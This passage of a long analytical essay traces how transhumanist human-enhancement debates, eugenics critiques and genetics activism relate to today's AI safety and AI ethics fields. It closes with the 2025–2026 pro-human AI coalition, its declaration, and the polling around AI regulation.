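In his FAQ, Bostrom gives the transhumanist answer to worries about inequality, which is that new technologies usually start expensive and become cheap. He points out that an ordinary person with a CD player can hear better musicians than a king could five centuries ago. He concedes that the rich might buy intelligence first and then use it to get richer, and he proposes progressive taxation and public funding, including genetic enhancements paid for by social security. Joy, who is more worried, fears that genetic engineering might split people into "separate and unequal species", which would undermine the equality on which democracy rests. Birch reports that opponents of enhancement make a different complaint, that new technologies will not solve inequality.

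The current worry about AI is partly about access, as when the IEET proposes guaranteed computing power for everyone. The larger worry is about control, which falling prices don't address. The king's subjects could have had excellent music and still had no say in how he governed. A free chatbot on every phone would likewise give its users no influence over the company that owns it, or over who keeps the profits when it replaces workers. In the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, a broad coalition objects to AI that replaces people in more and more roles while "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

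Bostrom saw this problem too, warning elsewhere in the FAQ that programmers or a corporation might build the first superintelligence to serve only themselves. He classed that as an existential risk even if nobody died, because most of humanity would permanently lose its share of the future. Within AI safety, concern about a small group seizing control through AI therefore passed from Bostrom to the governance researchers his institute later hired. The broader demand that workers and the public share the gains is a case of convergence, since trade unions were making it about factory machinery long before anybody proposed to sell genes for intelligence.

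### Dignity changes sides

In the 2000s, "dignity" was mainly a bioconservative word. Kass and Fukuyama used it against enhancement, and Bostrom had the foolish adviser use it in his fable about the dragon. In the FAQ he rejected the view that moral status depends on belonging to the human species, calling it "human racist". Twenty-three years later, the Future of Life Institute, which Buterin and Musk helped to fund, wants AI that "protects dignity and liberty". Safety advocates who object to machines replacing people now use language that transhumanists once associated with their opponents.

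The word "dignity" has changed meaning. Kass thought people could lose dignity by accepting an enhancement they wanted and enjoyed. The declaration's supporters object to companies making other people unnecessary or powerless. A transhumanist can share that objection. Bostrom's FAQ says that people are "not disposable" and that the goal is to give them the option of becoming posthuman, not to replace them with better beings. Yudkowsky gave the word a third meaning in his "death with dignity" post, where a person earned dignity by improving humanity's odds of survival, however slightly.

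The safety advocates may have taken the word "dignity" from religious allies, who have long used it, or from human rights law, which has used it since 1948. Without a draft or an acknowledged source, nobody can show that they borrowed it from the bioconservatives.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

A sceptic could say that people make these arguments about every powerful technology, so tracing their origins is pointless. Two older disputes support this view.

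| Argument | Nuclear technology | Genetically modified crops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or hand over control | A 1946 American report proposed giving dangerous nuclear work to an international agency | European governments approved no new crops from about 1998 to 2004 |
| Burden of proof | Reactor builders must satisfy a licensing authority before they operate | European sellers need approval first; American regulators treat most such foods like ordinary ones |
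| Promote good uses, restrict bad ones | The 1968 non-proliferation treaty protects civilian power and restricts weapons | Joy thought rice with added vitamin A was probably good, if its makers took care |
| Who benefits | The treaty accepts five nuclear-armed states and asks the rest to abstain | Companies own patents on seeds that farmers need |
| Human or natural limits | Rarely central | The future King Charles said in 1998 that such work belonged to God |

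Before the first atomic test, nuclear physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, an early version of the extinction argument. Joy reports that they went ahead after a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million.

Most of the general arguments, including calls for a halt, disputes over the burden of proof and complaints about ownership, would probably have followed ChatGPT even without the human enhancement debates. Some came to AI directly from older disputes about other technologies. Bill Joy took his model of relinquishment from arms control, and Max More developed his proactionary principle partly by considering farm chemicals.

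But the older disputes lack some features of the present one. Opposition to nuclear power did not come with a wish to enhance people, whereas Yudkowsky wants both a ban on superintelligence and more intelligent people. Nobody in the dispute over crops thought that the crops might rightfully replace humanity, as some people now think AI might. The sceptic's explanation also can't account for Buterin's use of the term "differential", or for Benson-Tilsen applying a test from a 2006 paper on enhancement to the risk from AI. General worries can recur independently, but a technical term or a named test usually comes from someone who has used it before.

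## AI ethics, the critics of genetics and the charge of eugenics

AI ethics scholars are best known in this dispute for accusing others of transhumanism. But before they wrote about AI, some of them argued about human genetics alongside the left-wing critics whom Hughes placed at the same end of his map as Kass. AI ethics may therefore also have roots in the enhancement debates, on the side opposed to transhumanism.

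### The Center for Genetics and Society

The Berkeley centre where Marcy Darnovsky worked began with meetings in 2000 among campaigners for social justice, women's health, the environment and disabled people's rights. Its first director, Richard Hayes, had been a Sierra Club organiser. Hayes (2006) recalled in *Opening Comments at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS)* that the campaigners feared a revival of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children.

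Hayes (2002), in *The Science and Politics of Genetically Modified Humans*, called for worldwide bans on reproductive cloning and heritable genetic modification. He argued that nearly all couples who carry a genetic disease could avoid passing it on by testing their embryos, so the main use of altering genes would be enhancement. He also argued that parents who disliked enhancement would still feel they had to use it to keep their children from falling behind. Part of this argument is weaker now, because companies use embryo testing itself to sell parents a choice of traits.

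The law professor Hank Greely suspected that the centre really objected to what was unnatural. Darnovsky replied in their published exchange, *All in the Genes* (Darnovsky and Greely 2008), that the centre based its opposition on equality and social justice. Kass's case, by contrast, depended on a view of what sex and parenthood are for.

Hayes also described a "post-human ideology" committed to the views that scientists should be free of social control, that markets should come first, and that social Darwinism is broadly right. His account resembles Gebru and Torres's, published 22 years later, and has a similar weakness. It fits the Extropians of the mid-1990s but not Hughes, who was secretary of the World Transhumanist Association when Hayes was writing and wanted regulation and public funding. The Center for Genetics and Society's online guide, *Advocates for transhuman*, was more careful.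 It acknowledged that most transhumanists reject openly racist eugenics, but said they share the older eugenicists' "obsession" with creating superior humans.

The centre reposted Gebru and Torres's paper in April 2024, so critics of genetics evidently recognised the argument, but the repost doesn't show that Gebru and Torres got it from them.

One warning from this circle sounds more like AI safety than AI ethics. Reynolds quotes George Annas's speech at the 2001 World Conference against Racism, in which he predicted "genetic genocide". Annas thought ordinary people would see posthumans as a threat and might try to kill them first, while posthumans might enslave or slaughter ordinary people for the same reason. Yudkowsky has a similar fear about machines.

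### Disability-rights critics

Disability-rights campaigners worried that a society obsessed with genetic perfection would regard disabled people as mistakes that someone should have prevented. According to a related argument, which philosophers call the expressivist objection, choosing against embryos with a disability expresses the view that people who have it are worth less. Defenders of testing reply that parents can want to spare a child pain without holding any opinion about people already alive. That may be true of one couple, but the reply is weaker when a health service offers the test to everybody and calls the result a success.

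Some disability scholars now apply the same criticism to AI. *Disabling Intelligences* (Quinn, 2026) discusses a book of the same name, which argues that AI systems are engines of discrimination and connects them to eugenics. But disabled people also became concerned with AI for reasons unrelated to genetics. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled residents received, and some lost many hours. Their lawyers fought it as a dispute over benefits.

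### Benjamin, Nelson and Roberts

Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, is the clearest example of someone who moved from genetics to AI. Her first book examined a California stem cell programme that, according to The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology*, silenced the poor and disabled research subjects it was supposed to listen to. In 2016 she published an article on genetic engineering and disability justice, and she signed the Center for Genetics and Society's *Open Letter Calls for Prohibition on Reproductive Human Germline Modification*.

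In 2016, Ruha Benjamin gave a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study called "Are Robots Racist?" In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, Benjamin (2024) remembers a mathematician assuring her that AI would eventually show people how to solve the problems she had raised. Her book *Race After Technology* followed in 2019. The 2024 essay is part of a series on the legacies of eugenics supported by the Center for Genetics and Society, whose newsletter featured a passage in which she calls IQ "above all, a eugenic concept".

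Alondra Nelson, also a sociologist, wrote about genetic ancestry testing and race. Her curriculum vitae at the Institute for Advanced Study lists advisory posts on the ethics of genomics up to 2021. She then joined the White House science office, where she led work on the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and later advised a civil rights coalition on technology. In a lecture abstract for the University of Mainz, she treats AI as the latest of four stages in genetics research, after the Human Genome Project, searches for genes linked to traits, and scores that combine many genes.

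Nelson's *An ELSI for AI* (2025) borrows from genetics. In 1990 the Human Genome Project began setting aside part of its budget, eventually about 5%, for research on "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI). Nelson wants something similar for AI, with community engagement at its centre, according to Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025). Dolan, Lee and Cho ask whether an ELSI programme can serve the public interest while it depends on a share of the genome institute's own budget. AI ethics has already faced a more severe form of this dependence. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, the kind of system Google was building.

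Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has the weakest connection to AI. She wrote *Killing the Black Body*, on race and reproduction, and *Fatal Invention*, on race in genetics. She also sits on the board of the Center for Genetics and Society (*Advisory Board*). She has criticised algorithms that predict crime or child neglect, but she came to that subject mainly through her work on policing and child welfare.

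Benjamin and Roberts belong to a three-year project on eugenics that the centre launched with money from the Mellon Foundation. The Center for Genetics and Society's membership list, *Confronting Eugenics Members*, has 35 names, including several disability-rights advocates. It doesn't include Gebru or any of the other well-known computer scientists in AI ethics.

### Computer science, labour and civil rights

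Those computer scientists came from elsewhere; Gebru, for example, worked on computer vision. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Whose Safety?* traces AI ethics to such audits and to similar studies of health care and search engines.

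American civil rights law supplied part of the method. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring test is suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, and the employer is expected to justify the test. Computer scientists adopted this rule as a test for software, along with the legal term "disparate impact".

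AI ethics also has an older root in concern about labour. In 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, to warn him that automatic factories would put his members out of work. People in AI safety also trace their field to Wiener, because he warned about machines too fast to interrupt, so the two fields share a forerunner who was neither a transhumanist nor a critic of genetics.

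Few of the papers that AI ethics researchers now publish at conferences are about labour. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to sort 4,226 ethics papers by subject. Fairness and discrimination accounted for 42% and privacy and surveillance for 23%, but only 58 papers were about labour or data work. A list of 102 ethics terms that Roytburg and Miller compiled from surveys of the field has a similar emphasis. It includes "disparate impact", "protected class" and "worker surveillance", but nothing about genes or eugenics. The closest term is "informed consent", which comes from medical ethics.

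Some prominent scholars in AI ethics came from the enhancement debates, as did a model for funding ethical research and much of the field's language about eugenics. The field would very probably exist without those debates, because problems such as facial recognition's failures on darker-skinned women would have arisen anyway.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate AI ethics and AI safety are. They narrowed 102,329 conference papers to 6,442, by 20,690 authors, using keyword and language-model filters. They then scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from their list of 114 safety terms. A score of 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics, and only 9.5% of papers were mixed, with scores in between.

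Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If people in two fields of similar size chose collaborators without regard to field, the figure would be about half, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research is probably less complete than it appears from the 83.1% of collaborations that stayed within one field, because 51% of these authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their field. Those figures imply 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every one between the two fields. Collaborations within a field therefore make up 4.91 of every 5.91, or 83.1%, without counting any third group. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left the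 mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side.

They also tested whether a few people hold the fields together, and compared the real network with one whose "safety" and "ethics" labels they had randomly shuffled.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
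| The same, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields extremely fragile. But the first two rows barely change when the labels are random, so the dependence on a few hubs mostly reflects the structure of the whole network. The third row is better evidence of a divide, but it shows that only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% of mixed pairs and 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. On this measure, AI ethics is more scattered than cut off from safety, as one might expect of a field with roots in several disciplines.

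Joint authorship is only one form of contact, since people also read and argue with work they would never co-author. A gap that opened by 2020 also can't show whether the two fields had a common origin, which is what the charge of eugenics is about.

### The evidence for a eugenic ancestry

Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI back to Anglo-American eugenics. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make human improvement possible within one generation.

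Julian Huxley connects the first wave of eugenics to transhumanism. His 1957 essay popularised the word "transhumanism", and two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Unlike the eugenicists most people now imagine, he opposed Nazi race theory and had co-written a 1935 book attacking it. Bostrom acknowledged him as a forerunner in his 2005 history of transhumanism. But the organised movement began thirty years after Huxley's essay, among Californian libertarians who would have loathed a government breeding programme.

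Some philosophers accept the word "eugenics" for what they defend. In 1998 Nicholas Agar argued for a "liberal eugenics" in which parents, not governments, choose their children's genes. In 2001 Julian Savulescu, who told Bostrom about the money that started the Oxford institute, argued that parents have a moral reason to select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He did not want the law to enforce this, but he went beyond defending parents' freedom to choose by saying how they ought to use it.

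In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom considered an older eugenic worry, that the species might become less intelligent because intellectual achievers have fewer children. He gave the danger little weight because measured IQ was rising and he expected genetic engineering to arrive long before evolution could do much.

In 2014 he and Carl Shulman calculated what embryo selection might achieve. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of two embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it, so the expected gains are

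0.56 × 7.5 ≈ 4.2 points

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

They were estimating one possible route to greater intelligence, and Bostrom expected machines to reach it first. But anyone who ranks embryos this way accepts that intelligence is good to select for and that a single number can measure it.

The most damaging document is an email that Bostrom, then a student, sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. He wrote that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur while discussing how such statements offend. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the message. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for differences in ability, but left the question of genetic differences between groups to others, saying it was outside his expertise. An Oxford investigation concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The email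 is strong evidence that one founder once held a belief common among the early eugenicists, but it is not much evidence about the thousands of other people on the list, or about people who joined AI safety decades later.

### The replies

Transhumanists usually reply that, unlike eugenicists, they oppose coercion and want people to choose. That difference matters to anyone a state might sterilise, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, but it doesn't refute the charge. Galton hoped mainly to persuade gifted people to marry early and have large families, so coercion can't be what defines eugenics. People can also feel compelled without any law, like the parents Hayes describes, who fear that their children will fall behind.

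Hughes replies that transhumanists descend from J.B.S. Haldane, who rejected state eugenics. By the 1930s Haldane was indeed attacking sterilisation laws, and the arithmetic was on his side. Suppose a child develops a condition only by inheriting two copies of a gene, and the condition affects one birth in 10,000. The gene's frequency, q, is then 1 in 100, because q² = 1/10,000. If no affected person ever has children, the frequency after t generations is

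q / (1 + tq)

If a recessive allele has a frequency of 0.01, sterilising everyone with the condition would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to halve that frequency, because nearly all the copies are in healthy carriers. But this shows only that sterilisation is ineffective. Embryo selection and gene editing could work much faster, so someone who objected to eugenics only on practical grounds would have no reason to oppose them.

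Haldane is also an awkward forerunner for transhumanists. His 1923 essay *Daedalus*, which they admire, imagined a future in which a few superior men and women became the parents of children grown in artificial wombs, saving civilisation from the high birth rate of its "less desirable members". He came to reject the eugenic laws of his day, but the essay contains the same worry about fertility that Bostrom raised in 2002.

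The best reply to the charge of eugenics is that eugenics appealed to people across the political spectrum. The socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb supported it, as did John Maynard Keynes and Winston Churchill, and Sweden sterilised tens of thousands of people under governments that were building a welfare state. Campaigners for birth control and nature conservation were involved too. Descent from eugenicists would therefore discredit much of the modern left as well as transhumanism.

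The link between transhumanism and AI safety is weaker still, since stopping a machine from killing people has nothing to do with heredity. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their warnings. Yudkowsky does want smarter humans, but he has said so publicly since at least 2002.

*Whose Safety?* looks for the influence of eugenics in AI safety research itself. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none named black communities. It concludes that this neglect reflects the field's eugenic roots. But it counted most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety, and it acknowledges that part of the result follows from those definitions. It also didn't check for mentions of race in papers that were about neither safety nor ethics. If abstracts on faster image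 recognition never mention race either, the omission is a habit of technical writing and needs no eugenic explanation.

### What an origin can prove

The genetic fallacy, which has nothing to do with genes, is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Statistics shows why this is a mistake. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed the mathematics of correlation partly to study heredity, as Aubrey Clayton recounts in the essay series the Center for Genetics and Society supports. Researchers now use statistics to expose racial bias in software, and Pearson's opinions don't make their results less sound.

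Knowing where a claim came from can still help people decide what to check. The historian Emily Merchant told UC Davis that researchers who search for genes linked to schooling and income often seem unaware that eugenicists laid the foundations of their field. Someone who knows that history has a reason to check whether a test score measures ability or privilege. Depending on the claim, its origin may reveal an unstated premise, a conflict of interest or a bias that everyone involved shares.

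Safety advocates claim that a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the future. The history of intelligence testing draws attention to a premise behind this claim, that intelligence is a single quantity that brings power as it grows. The premise also appears in AI research. In 2023, Microsoft researchers opened a paper on GPT-4 with a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics. That statement also defended IQ tests and reported racial gaps in average scores. The claim about machines mostly doesn't depend on the premise, because a machine that was better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion would be dangerous whatever its IQ. Embryo selection for intelligence depends on the premise much more, since someone has to choose a number to select for.

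Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, claims that slowing AI causes deaths. He may be right, since people do die when medicines arrive late. But his financial interest is a good reason to ask which treatments he expects, how soon, and whether he has accounted for the people AI might harm.

AI ethics scholars also have a conflict of interest, though a smaller one, when they claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because they compete with safety researchers for grants and attention. *Whose Safety?* reports that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% and nearly quadrupled in number. But the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the general AI conferences. So safety has not displaced ethics in research as a whole, though it may have done so among legislators or donors, which the study didn't measure.

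The pro-human movement claims that machines should not replace people. Everyone who has signed its declaration is human, and so is everyone who will judge it. Moravec or Larry Page would call that a bias, and humans do have a stake in the answer. But that stake doesn't settle whether the claim is right, just as a tenant's stake in keeping his home doesn't settle whether the landlord may evict him.

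## Whether today's alliances follow the lines of the enhancement debates

The pro-human movement joins people who disagree about most other things. Hughes and the science writer Ronald Bailey both predicted such alliances two decades ago, but expected them to form over human enhancement. Their forecasts differed, and Hughes's is easier to defend.

### What Hughes and Bailey predicted

Hughes presented his third axis, biopolitics, as a forecast in December 2002. He expected biotechnology to produce alliances that cut across existing ones, while disputes over economics and culture continued. He compared the moment to 1864, when Marx helped found the International Workingmen's Association. Intellectuals and activists were already defining the divisions, but nobody had yet organised mass parties around them.

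Bailey went further in *Trans-Human Expressway*, his review of *Citizen Cyborg* for *Reason*. He predicted that the "chief ideological divide" of the century would be between transhumanists and bioconservatives. He thought technology would scramble politics so thoroughly that Hughes's plans for government health care and guaranteed incomes would seem quaint. He also warned that a majority might vote to ban promising technologies, a danger he thought Hughes had discounted.

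Both men could point to Jeremy Rifkin, a former socialist activist who campaigned against biotechnology. Hughes describes how Rifkin united Catholic conservatives and feminists against surrogate motherhood, and Greens and the Christian right against patents on DNA. In 2001 Rifkin called the stem cell dispute the beginning of a "new politics of biology". But his alliances were fragile. By Hughes's hostile account, more than a hundred bioethicists and progressives signed a Rifkin petition in 2002 that implicitly endorsed a Republican bill to criminalise research using embryos, and many didn't realise they were endorsing the bill. An institute that brought together a dozen progressives and a dozen religious conservatives in 2003 was largely defunct by 2009.

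Confirming either forecast therefore requires showing that people's views on enhancement predict which side they take, as well as finding left and right allied. For Bailey to be right, those views must also matter more than economics or culture. Both men were thinking mainly of biotechnology, so even applying their forecasts to AI is a generous reading.

### The statement and the declaration

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a conditional ban. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute has since recorded about 134,000 signatures.

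The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers much more. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that coalition members wrote it in a series of workshops, met in New Orleans in late January 2026 to ratify it, and published it on 4 March. Its 33 principles include the ban on superintelligence, off-switches for powerful systems, and independent review of highly autonomous systems before development. Companies would have to test chatbots for psychological harms before release and label content that people could mistake for human work. They could not receive government bailouts, and their executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

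The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains a sentence that Leon Kass might have written: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." The complaint is surprising from this safety organisation because Vitalik Buterin, who supports life extension, largely funded it. The declaration links to Sam Altman's blog post about merging with machines, probably as an example of "altering".

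But the institute signed the preamble in its own name, and signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles that follow. None of the 33 principles mentions genes, embryos, ageing or brain implants, so a supporter of radical life extension could endorse them all.

The principle closest to the old dispute is "No AI Personhood". Unlike the transhumanists, the declaration's supporters would deny legal personhood to every AI, however intelligent. This is a bioconservative rule, but they also say that developers should not design systems that "deserve personhood". That clause makes sense only if a machine could deserve personhood, which is the transhumanists' reason for rejecting the rule. A bioconservative who believes that only humans can have rights would not need the clause.

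### Who signed

The declaration's endorsers, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), show how broad the coalition is. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed again. Ralph Nader, who had sided with religious conservatives over Terri Schiavo, also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of corporate power in AI.

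Two less famous signatories do not fit the forecasts. Joe Allen, whom Bannon hired to attack transhumanism, signed the same text as Malo Bourgon of MIRI. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants people to become much smarter. London Futurists, a group chaired by the transhumanist David Wood, also endorsed the text. Hughes's third axis puts Allen on the opposite side from Yudkowsky and Wood.

The older bioconservative organisations are mostly absent from the declaration's endorsers. In 2009, Hughes listed five religious and four left-wing groups that opposed enhancement. The president of one of the nine, Ryan T. Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, signed the declaration, and The New Atlantis, the magazine the center launched, is among the endorsing organisations. The other eight groups, including the Center for Genetics and Society and Friends of the Earth, are not. A missing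 signature doesn't prove disagreement, and some of these groups may no longer exist. The list is also rough, with several repeated names and one organisation called "Self". But if the new coalition had grown out of the old one, more of the older groups would probably have endorsed the declaration.

Comparing a few prominent people's positions on the two subjects shows how far one predicts the other.

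| Person | Human enhancement | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Allen | Against | Signed the declaration |
| Pope Leo XIV | Criticises transhumanism | Wants AI freed from monopoly and open to public debate |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | For | Wants a ban on superintelligence |
| Max More | For | Opposes a pause |
| James Hughes | For | Wants public control of powerful systems |
| Sam Altman | For, and invests in it | Runs a leading AI company |

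The two opponents of enhancement both want to restrain AI, while its supporters disagree with one another about almost everything to do with AI. A person's view of enhancement may therefore be a reasonable guide to their view of AI if they are a bioconservative, but a poor one if they are a transhumanist. Six well-known people are not a fair sample, but the third axis is useful only if it predicts views on AI at both ends.

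### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute brought several hundred people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026. The speakers included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and the archbishop of San Francisco, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, also spoke.

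Bernie Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, the same two aims as a bill Sanders had announced with Casar. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

Bannon, who spoke after Sanders, also attacked the "oligarchs" of the technology industry. But he wanted the president to act alone, because Congress would take too long, and he opposed any partnership with Beijing. Curi reports that he called for the United States to "quarantine" its AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, and that he demanded an end to chip sales.

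Sanders and Bannon disagree over China, and this affects the whole plan. Sanders needs Chinese cooperation because a ban on American companies alone would leave their Chinese competitors free to continue. Bannon wants to make China unable to compete. A negotiator might offer chips in exchange for a treaty, but Bannon's demand for "no chips" rules out that offer.

Bannon's nationalism belongs on Hughes's old cultural axis, which explains this split better than the third axis does. The older disputes still divide the new coalition on its most important foreign policy question, which supports Hughes's prediction that they would continue rather than Bailey's expectation that they would fade.

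### Investors, libertarians and the Trump administration

The opposing alliance includes technology investors, libertarians, and Trump and his allies in Congress. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies should police safety themselves. Trump made the same point about competition, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

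*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) calls the investors the "Tech Right". They believe that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Libertarians such as Max More hold a similar position for a different reason, which is that they fear the global authority that would have to enforce a pause.

Social conservatives were supposed to belong to this alliance too. Ehrett (2026) recalls in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a "tech–family alliance" in February 2025. She argued that technology could help families by making remote work easier and education cheaper. Ehrett thinks the partnership collapsed within a year because the two sides had incompatible views of what a person is and AI made the conflict impossible to ignore. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies went further when he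 endorsed the declaration, accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

This is the best argument that today's alliances follow the lines of the enhancement debates. But Ehrett was writing in The New Atlantis, which has opposed enhancement since it began, and most of his examples are familiar cultural grievances. He lists abortion pills, online gambling and visas for people who sell erotic videos alongside a "new eugenics" in Silicon Valley. Toscano's charge is also a poor fit for Trump, who defends AI on grounds of national power and has not called for people to become posthuman. Even Marc Andreessen, whose firm employs Boyle, rejects the idea that machines should replace humanity.

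Not all Republican politicians support the administration's position, either. Blackburn appeared at the Assembly, and in March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI companions.

### Where the AI laboratories fit

Days before the Assembly, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development so that people could keep AI under control. Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated. The companies' leaders were now closer to Sanders than to the White House on how fast AI should be developed. Bannon treated their warnings as a confession that the "oligarchs" had lied about the dangers.

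The companies still don't belong in the pro-human alliance, because they are trying to build increasingly capable systems, while the declaration's supporters want to forbid the most capable ones and punish executives for disasters. The companies also don't form one bloc, since Anthropic funded one side of the midterm campaign and OpenAI's president funded the other.

OpenAI is especially hard to place. Its president has spent money on politics, its chief executive has invested in embryo editing and brain-computer links, and its leaders have asked for a slowdown. Views on human enhancement can't explain that combination. Competition explains some of it, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, while a slowdown that binds everyone puts it at much less of a disadvantage. Its leaders may also be frightened by what they are building. Either motive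 is compatible with any opinion about gene editing.

### Whether voters divide on this axis

A new political divide needs large groups of voters on both sides. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% want less. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether they cared more about safety or innovation and what they thought of Trump's AI policy.

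| Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 15% | 40% |

Democrats and Republicans were seven points apart on safety, but 36 points apart when the question mentioned Trump. Voters of both parties mostly want caution, and they judge the president's policy partly by what they think of him. Among Republicans, 42% gave no opinion on his policy.

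The Future of Life Institute's own poll in February supports the same conclusion, but less reliably. It found that 89% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and 73% of Trump's voters, preferred a future in which people stay in charge of AI to one with fast progress, few heavy rules and markets that decide what works. But the first option also promised privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, so many people who chose it may have wanted only some of it.

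Support for caution weakens when voters think about China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were nevertheless split, as Sanders and Bannon were, on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

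Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI. In late September, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier gave Republicans a small lead. If voters already saw AI as the main dividing line in politics, as Bailey's forecast requires, they would probably have a firmer idea of which party was on their side.

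Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, by Gage's count. Opponents probably chose places where they expected to win, and almost half the measures were in Ohio, but such lopsided results suggest agreement across party lines. In the congressional elections on the same day, Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, an ordinary swing against the president's party.

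None of these polls tests the third axis directly, because the published results don't compare the same people's views on AI and on enhancement. Hughes noted in 2020 that education, scientific knowledge and religiosity strongly predicted support for gene therapies and brain-computer links. A pollster could ask whether people who reject those technologies also want to restrict AI. If many of the 66% who want more regulation would be willing to edit a disease out of their children's genes, the two disputes divide the public differently.

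Bailey's warning about majorities has held up better than his main forecast, though the technology is different. He feared that voters would ban technologies for remaking the human body. In the institute's poll, 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, and 9% opposed it.

### Jobs, children and distrust of companies

On Hughes's original two-axis map, social democrats and populists are on the same side of economics and differ over culture, so no third axis is needed to explain why Sanders and Bannon agree. In 2020 Hughes cited a poll in which about a third of culturally conservative voters were closer to Democrats on protecting Social Security and limiting corporate influence. Bannon's argument about billionaires was therefore likely to find an audience whether or not the billionaires were interested in life extension. Meyerson (2026), in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift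 in American Politics?*, similarly thinks that economic populism is replacing culture-war populism.

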